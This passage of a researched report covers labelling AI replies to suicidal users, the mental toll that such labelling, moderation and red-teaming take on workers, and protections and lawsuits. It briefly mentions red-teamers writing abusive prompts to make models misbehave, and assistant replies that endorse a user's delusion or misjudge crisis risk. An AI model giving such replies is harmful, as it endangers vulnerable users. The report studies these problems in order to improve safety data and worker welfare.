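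The basic rules also don't address much of the problem. Common Sense Media, which tested Claude with teenagers in mind, found that Claude offered crisis resources but didn't reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere. In *K-Bench*, 125 configurations of 33 models averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but only 79.9 for exploring the person's risk. An AI judge calibrated against clinicians gave these scores, so they are approximate. Still, a developer with a limited budget should probably spend less on checking for hotline numbers and more on checking whether the assistant asked the right questions. Clinicians agreed less often about risk exploration (82.1% of comparisons, against 98.2% for clinical judgement), so reliable labels for it will cost more.

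With separate labels for safety and quality, a developer could reject dangerous answers, however warm, and train for warmth using only the safe ones. Separate labels take more of a clinician's time, and extra questions don't always add information. The psychiatrists in Jafari's study scored severity and likelihood of harm so similarly (a correlation of 0.914) that one question would have provided almost the same information.

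Clinicians could also discuss a conflict before choosing a final label. This should work well for oversights, such as the missed crisis line. Jafari and colleagues warn that discussion may produce conformity instead of better judgement, and a junior clinician could easily give way to a senior one. Discussion also requires several expensive people to be free at once. Vowels and colleagues used a cheaper method. They took the most common rating and had two members of the research team review ties and discrepancies, but this gives those two people a lot of influence. Whichever method a developer uses, it should keep the original labels so that it can see which disagreements were mistakes.

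Jafari and colleagues favour keeping every clinician's label. They suggest that clinicians state their outlook before they start, so that the dataset records a 4 from a safety-first clinician and a 2 from a culturally informed one instead of their average of 3. Answers that clinicians strongly disagree on could also go to human review. The developer has to pay several clinicians to label each answer and still decide how the assistant should behave. A crisis service can choose the outlook that suits its callers, but the developer of a general assistant can't know in advance whether a user will be curious or in danger.

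Finally, developers can involve people who have been suicidal or have cared for someone who was. Bentley and colleagues consulted people with lived experience when they wrote their rubric. Such people may be better able than B to judge whether a reply would have made them close the chat. They may also miss a clinical danger, and one person's crisis is a poor guide to other people's. Jafari and colleagues expect that including patients, carers and peer supporters would increase disagreement. For a question like B's, their input could be worth the added disagreement.

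## What does the work do to annotators?

A full-time annotator who labels crisis conversations may read dozens in a day. The best measurements of how this kind of work affects people come from content moderators, who review users' posts for online platforms and remove those that break the rules. Moderators see more images and decide faster than people who compare an assistant's answers, so the results apply only roughly to annotators. The evidence about annotators comes from interviews, lawsuits and the press. It can show that people have reported harm, but not how common the harm is.

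### Four kinds of exposure

The most familiar kind of exposure is reading violent or sexual text. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME investigation, reported that outsourced workers in Kenya had read such text for OpenAI. According to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content*, OpenAI sent its contractor tens of thousands of passages, beginning in November 2021. Some were graphic accounts of child sexual abuse, torture and self-harm. The workers were labelling text for a tool that detects harmful content rather than choosing between answers, but annotators who judge harmlessness can encounter the same subjects. People who witness others' trauma through their work can develop secondary traumatic stress, with symptoms such as intrusive thoughts and poor sleep.

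Some annotators write abusive text themselves. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem, as Anthropic's annotators did for its 2022 harmlessness data. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this work has its own risks, because testers may have to think and write like a white supremacist or a child abuser. They may then suffer moral injury, the guilt or shame that can follow acting against one's values.

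People can react to such a test as if someone were being hurt, even though no real person is. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a character they knew wasn't real. The participants showed physical signs of stress, and still showed some when the character communicated only by text. This is evidence of stress during the task but not of lasting illness.

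Messages from grieving or suicidal users can strain annotators even when they contain nothing abusive, because annotators must pay close attention to someone's pain without being able to help. The annotator has to imagine how each reply would feel to the user, then moves on to the next conversation without learning what happened. Even therapists, who can respond to their patients, can develop compassion fatigue when they hear about similar troubles day after day, and feel less for the people they are trying to help.

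Finally, some people perform intimacy or care. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) reports for 404 Media that sex chatbots, like AI training and moderation, rely on underpaid Kenyan workers. Someone who plays a loving partner for hours has to show feelings she doesn't have, and may find it hard to stop when the shift ends. Pendse and colleagues describe a similar problem among actors, some of whom have had their characters' nightmares or mistaken a character's thoughts for their own. This is only an analogy, and none of the surveys below covers companion products.

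### How pay, secrecy and insecure work add to the strain

Piece rates penalise people for taking a break after reading something upsetting. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed complaints in four European countries, five in total, against the data company Scale AI over its freelance platform, Outlier. According to CNA's *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, a researcher who interviewed Outlier's workers said the platform had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. A worker who slept for eight of those hours would have to average less than five minutes per task. Clubic's *IA : des travailleurs de l'ombre portent plainte*, a French report on the same complaints, describes tasks with a 20-minute limit. Workers who exceed it allegedly have their $20 hourly pay halved.

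The complaints also allege that up to 19 trackers monitor workers, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. If so, a worker who looks away from the screen for a few minutes may worry about how the pause will look. Scale rejected the claims as unfounded. In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says workers know their pay rates before accepting a task and choose whether to turn on the screen-recording tool, which only certain projects use.

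Secrecy agreements stop people from talking about what they have seen. A red-teamer who can't describe her day to her partner loses an ordinary source of comfort, and the public is less likely to hear about bad conditions. Pendse and colleagues suggest that these agreements, which cover the weaknesses workers find in a model, may not cover the workers' feelings, but an annotator without a lawyer may not want to rely on that distinction.

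Insecure work makes it harder to refuse a task. The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet’s worst content so AI can moderate* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, describes Raina Singh, whose job began with short messages and scams. After six months, her employer moved her without notice to a project involving child sexual abuse material. When she complained, her manager told her it was "God's work". Another woman in the article, Monsumi Murmu, reviews at least 800 images and videos a day for about 20,000 rupees a month, or about one rupee per item if she works 25 days a month.

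Contractors may also lack health benefits to cover treatment. A company can therefore create a risk whose costs fall on the worker and never appear in the company's own accounts.

### What surveys have measured

In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. They measured distress with the CORE-10, a set of ten questions about the past week, scored from 0 to 40. The table compares their results with those they quote from earlier anonymous surveys.

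| Measure | Earlier surveys | 2025 company survey |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Distress score of 13 or more, associated with depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Low wellbeing | 27.4% | 28.8% |

The company survey is more reliable in one respect, because 80% of the moderators answered it, while the earlier surveys may have attracted people with a grievance. But it includes only current moderators, and those hurt most by the work may have left. Neither column shows how much of the distress the work caused, since there was no comparison group of similar people in other jobs. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

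Pendse and colleagues report that 93.1% of moderators in an earlier survey by Spence's team had moderate to severe distress. Spence and DeMarco's own summary of that team's earlier work gives 34.6%, so the higher figure shouldn't be used without checking the original.

More than a quarter of the moderators in the 2025 survey saw content they found distressing every day. Compared with moderators who saw it less than monthly, this group scored 4.7 points higher for distress and 8.9 points higher on a secondary trauma scale that runs from 17 to 85. These gaps are substantial, at about two-thirds and three-quarters of a standard deviation.

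Nearly all of the difference in distress was between moderators with daily exposure and everyone else. Those with weekly or monthly exposure scored only about 0.2 points higher than those with less. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, meaning that more exposure goes with more harm, but their figures look more like a single jump at daily exposure. It is also unclear whether exposure caused the distress or the reverse, because the survey asked how often people saw content they found distressing, and someone who is already depressed may find more of the same material distressing.

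The longest of these studies comes from TaskUs, an outsourcing company that measured its own staff. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators who were offered a resilience programme. Their average secondary traumatic stress stayed near 21 on a scale from 10 to 50 and didn't rise significantly over roughly the first year of employment. Burnout rose slightly, while resilience and satisfaction with helping others fell slightly.

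Only 131 of the 311 participants supplied data for the last stage, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the others had left the company, joined too late or ignored the survey. The published averages imply that burnout at the second stage averaged 19.4 among those who didn't complete the third survey, compared with 17.7 among those who did. TaskUs had also screened everyone psychologically before hiring them, and the study had no comparison group without the programme. It therefore can't show whether the programme protected anyone, or what would happen to people who hadn't been screened.

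*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a clinical case of post-traumatic stress disorder in a content moderator. One case shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens.

These results may overstate or understate the risk to preference annotators. Text is usually less shocking than video, and the virtual Milgram participants reacted less strongly to text. But moderators often decide within 10 to 30 seconds, whereas an annotator comparing replies to a suicidal user has to read the whole conversation carefully. A developer could find out which by giving its annotators the CORE-10 when they start and every few months after that, including after they leave.

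### What workers have told interviewers

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted that little empirical research existed on how red-teaming affects people. Pendse and colleagues, who collected no data of their own, cite an interview study in which red-teamers described nightmares, guilt and constant alertness. They felt worse about themselves as they got better at the work, because success could seem to reveal something sinister about the person who thought of the prompt. When Anthropic measured its own red-teamers' wellbeing, however, they felt positive about the tasks. People who enjoy red-teaming for a few sessions may react differently from people who do it for years.

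Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red-teaming. The paper describes a mental toll that organisations didn't acknowledge, and reports that pornography testing was reassigned from men to women. Only two of the 17 were women, so the study offers limited evidence of how the women given that work experienced it.

The largest interview study here is *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), for which the labour-rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. The workers described post-traumatic stress, dependence on drugs or alcohol, exploitative contracts and the obstruction of unions. The study combines two occupations, and its interviews can't show how common these problems are among all workers.

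The companies dispute parts of this account, according to a summary of their replies by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). Meta said it requires its contractors to provide round-the-clock, on-site support from trained practitioners. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims. A contractual requirement doesn't show that workers get the support, and outsiders can't easily assess a company's investigation of itself. But interviews can't establish what a particular contractor provided either.

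Problems also occur in rich countries. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes complaints from data workers in the United States, including time pressure, unpaid training and a lack of mental health protections.

### Lawsuits and press investigations

The lawsuit closest to preference annotation is *Schuster v. Scale AI*, which six contractors brought in a federal court in California in January 2025 on behalf of a larger group. *Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability*, a law firm's account in Workforce Bulletin, lists claims of negligence and unfair competition. The contractors allege that they had to enter and monitor material about suicide, sexual predation and violence, sometimes in traumatic conversations that lasted for hours with an AI that kept asking follow-up questions. They say this caused depression, anxiety and post-traumatic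 stress disorder.

According to Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content*, the workers allege that nobody warned them about the subject matter and that they never received the counselling they had been promised. Scale disputes the lawsuit. It acknowledged that some safety projects involve sensitive content but said it doesn't take on projects that may include child sexual abuse material. The case was pending in 2025, and it is unclear whether the court has since ruled on the claims.

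Scale's $12.5 million settlement is separate from this case and covers claims about wages and employment status, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*. A court has given it preliminary approval. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) reports that Steve McKinney, the worker who started the settled case, also alleged that Scale didn't give workers enough time to draft responses to questions about self-harm and violence. The settlement doesn't establish that this allegation is true.

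Claims of psychological harm may never reach a public trial. In April 2025 a federal judge granted TikTok's request to send a former moderator's claim to private arbitration, because she had signed an arbitration agreement with the contractor that employed her (Courthouse News, *TikTok wins bid to force arbitration in class action over workplace harms*). Other workers may learn little from such a case even if the moderator wins. Regulators can also drop investigations, as the US Department of Labor did with Scale in May 2025 (Gazetteer SF, *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*).

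After the 2023 TIME investigation, OpenAI confirmed that Kenyan workers had helped build its detection tool. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023) gives their pay as $1.32 to $2 an hour. Their employer, Sama, had gone on to start a pilot project for OpenAI that involved images, some of them illegal in the United States, and had then cancelled all its work for the company. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* reports that Sama said it cancelled because of the content, but employees heard that the real reason was bad publicity about its work for Facebook.

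One of those workers, Richard Mathenge, told TIME, "We were dealing with serious trauma." In May 2023 he was among 150 African AI workers who voted to form a union. Kenyan workers have since organised through the Data Labelers Association as well, and were still fighting over low pay in 2026, according to Koebler's report. Context's *'Bosses see us as machines'* (2025) reports that moderators from the Philippines to Turkey have also united to demand better mental health support.

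### Which protections have evidence behind them?

Informed consent is the easiest protection to provide. Before people accept the work, the developer tells them what they will read, how often, and how it has affected others. A general warning about "sensitive content" doesn't prepare someone for a week of suicide notes, and consent to one project shouldn't count as consent to the next. Singh's case shows why. Warnings on individual tasks can help an annotator avoid opening a message about a child's death just before bed. TaskUs discussed the work with candidates before hiring them, but its study can't separate the effect of those discussions from the effects of other factors.

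An option to skip distressing tasks is useful only if it costs the annotator nothing. If she earns $5 per task, skipping four in a day would lose her $20, so she may read them anyway. A developer can offer another task at the same rate for each one she skips, or pay by the hour. Workforce Bulletin recommends that employers provide an opt-out. This is a sensible safeguard, but the recommendation alone doesn't show how much it reduces harm.

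Exposure limits and rotation have indirect support. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, weekly exposure looked little worse than rare exposure, so moving people from daily to weekly exposure might help considerably if exposure is causing the harm. Pendse and colleagues recommend varying red-teamers' assignments, based on advice for social workers. But rotation exposes more people, and managers may give the worst work to those least able to refuse it, as the pornography testing in China suggests.

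The evidence for technical filters is better for images than for text. Savio and colleagues cite studies in which blurring or filtering images reduced moderators' negative feelings without slowing the work much. A developer could hide the most graphic sentences of a text until the annotator chooses to read them. That would help someone who only has to label a story as violent, but an annotator can't judge a reply to a suicidal message without reading the message.

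Savio and colleagues describe another study, in which researchers showed moderators cute or awe-inspiring pictures and videos during their breaks. Moderators with more than two years' experience reported higher stress.

The evidence on counselling is mixed. Moderators in the 2025 survey who used their employer's wellbeing services had less secondary trauma than those who didn't, but the two groups did not differ significantly in general distress or wellbeing. Earlier surveys found no significant link between counselling and mental health or wellbeing. Distressed people may be more likely to seek counselling, which would hide some of its benefit. About 61% said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% said it improved their mental health.

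Workers who worried about confidentiality were much more distressed. Distress can make people more suspicious, so it may be causing the worry, but nobody should have to wonder whether a counsellor will report to the person who assigns tasks. An independent service that workers can keep using after their contracts end would remove one reason to avoid counselling. Workers also need time to attend. TaskUs paid moderators to attend its sessions during their shifts, and attendance was 80% to 90%.

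Peer support lets people discuss the work with others who understand it. Pendse and colleagues also borrow two practices from the theatre. In debriefing, performers talk about how a role felt. In de-roling, they do something to separate themselves from the character. A red-teamer might do this by using a different computer profile for abusive prompts and closing it when she finishes. Both practices take little effort, but Pendse and colleagues propose them by analogy and haven't tested them on red-teamers.

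Some workers are designing support themselves. Kauna Malgwi, a clinical psychologist who developed post-traumatic stress disorder after working as a Facebook moderator, has proposed a therapy programme for data workers through the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project on their conditions. She Writes AI Community's *Mental Health Support for Data Laborers* describes it as a pilot. Measuring participants before and after treatment, and comparing them with people on a waiting list, would provide evidence of whether it works, which most of these protections lack.

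### What the law adds

Some existing laws address the conditions that make the work worse. In California, a worker counts as an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free of its control, does work outside the company's usual business, and runs an independent business. A company that sells labelled data would struggle to show that labelling is outside its usual business. Employee status would bring more protections. Scale disputed the claims that led to its settlement.

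In Europe, noyb's complaints rely on data protection law, and the group wants regulators to fine Scale and examine how it assigns tasks. The EU's Platform Workers' Directive aims to improve working conditions and clarify who counts as an employee. Malgwi testified at the European Parliament in February 2024, and She Writes AI Community credits her with influencing the negotiations.

Courts can also recognise the injury itself. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish ruling that a moderator's mental health condition was work-related, and Meta's settlement of claims that it had failed to protect moderators from graphic content. These cases concern moderators, not preference annotators. An annotator in Kenya who works for an American developer through an intermediary would first have to establish which company is responsible and which country's courts can hear the claim.

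### Does strain make the labels worse?

There are good reasons to expect the work to affect how annotators label. Murmu says that after a while she stopped feeling disturbed and felt only "blank". An annotator in that state may stop noticing that a reply is cold, or rate a threat as milder than she would have in her first week. Pendse and colleagues also cite reports of moderators who gradually adopted the fringe views they were reviewing. Each change would bias labels in a consistent direction, so collecting more labels wouldn't correct it.

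Annotators make more random mistakes under time pressure. Someone trying to finish 200 tasks in a day has little time to notice that the kinder of two replies also endorses a delusion. A tired annotator might pick whichever reply mentions a crisis line.

A developer can test for these effects with little extra work by having annotators rate some items more than once. Exposure is a likely cause if annotators rate the same reply as less dismissive after three months of crisis conversations than they did in their first week, while the ratings of annotators on ordinary tasks don't change. Comparing labels from the start and end of a shift would show the effect of fatigue.

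Protections for annotators can change the labels too. Suppose 20 of 100 annotators have lost someone to suicide. Sixteen of them would call a certain reply dismissive, as would 24 of the other 80, so 40% object to it overall. If ten of the bereaved annotators opt out and eight of the remaining ten object, the share falls to 32 of 90, or 36%. The psychological screening that TaskUs uses could have a similar effect if it removes people who are especially sensitive to distress. Bereaved people should still be free to decline to read suicide notes. A developer can record how many people opt out, and separately ask willing people with lived experience to review a small sample, with support and good pay.

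### Moving the work to clinicians or models

Clinicians are better prepared for disclosures of distress because they have training, colleagues who understand the work, and usually other ways to earn a living. But compassion fatigue is a known problem in their profession. Spence and DeMarco also cite a review of lawyers and others who work with traumatised clients, in which greater exposure and a personal history of trauma were each associated with more secondary trauma. A psychiatrist who labels crisis conversations after a day of seeing patients adds to her exposure. Hiring clinicians for the hardest cases probably lowers the risk per conversation, but it does little to protect the lay annotators who label everything else.

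Models can take over much of the work, though people first had to read abusive text to train the tools that detect it. Models can also leave people with a worse mix of tasks. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* argues that AI has increased the burden on moderators, who now check its mistakes and still have to identify the most disturbing content.

Suppose ten annotators each read 100 conversations in a day, and 50 of the 1,000 are harrowing, so each person reads about five. The developer then has a model label the 900 easiest conversations and sends the other 100, including 45 of the harrowing ones, to a single annotator. People now read only 10% fewer harrowing conversations in total, but that annotator reads 45 in a day instead of about five.

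If the developer shared the 100 conversations among all ten people, each would read four or five harrowing ones, about as many as before, and spend the rest of the day on something else. Keeping all ten costs more than keeping one, so automation would save less money. The developer could also let the model label the harrowing conversations, which would spare people the most, but someone would still have to read a sample to check its labels.
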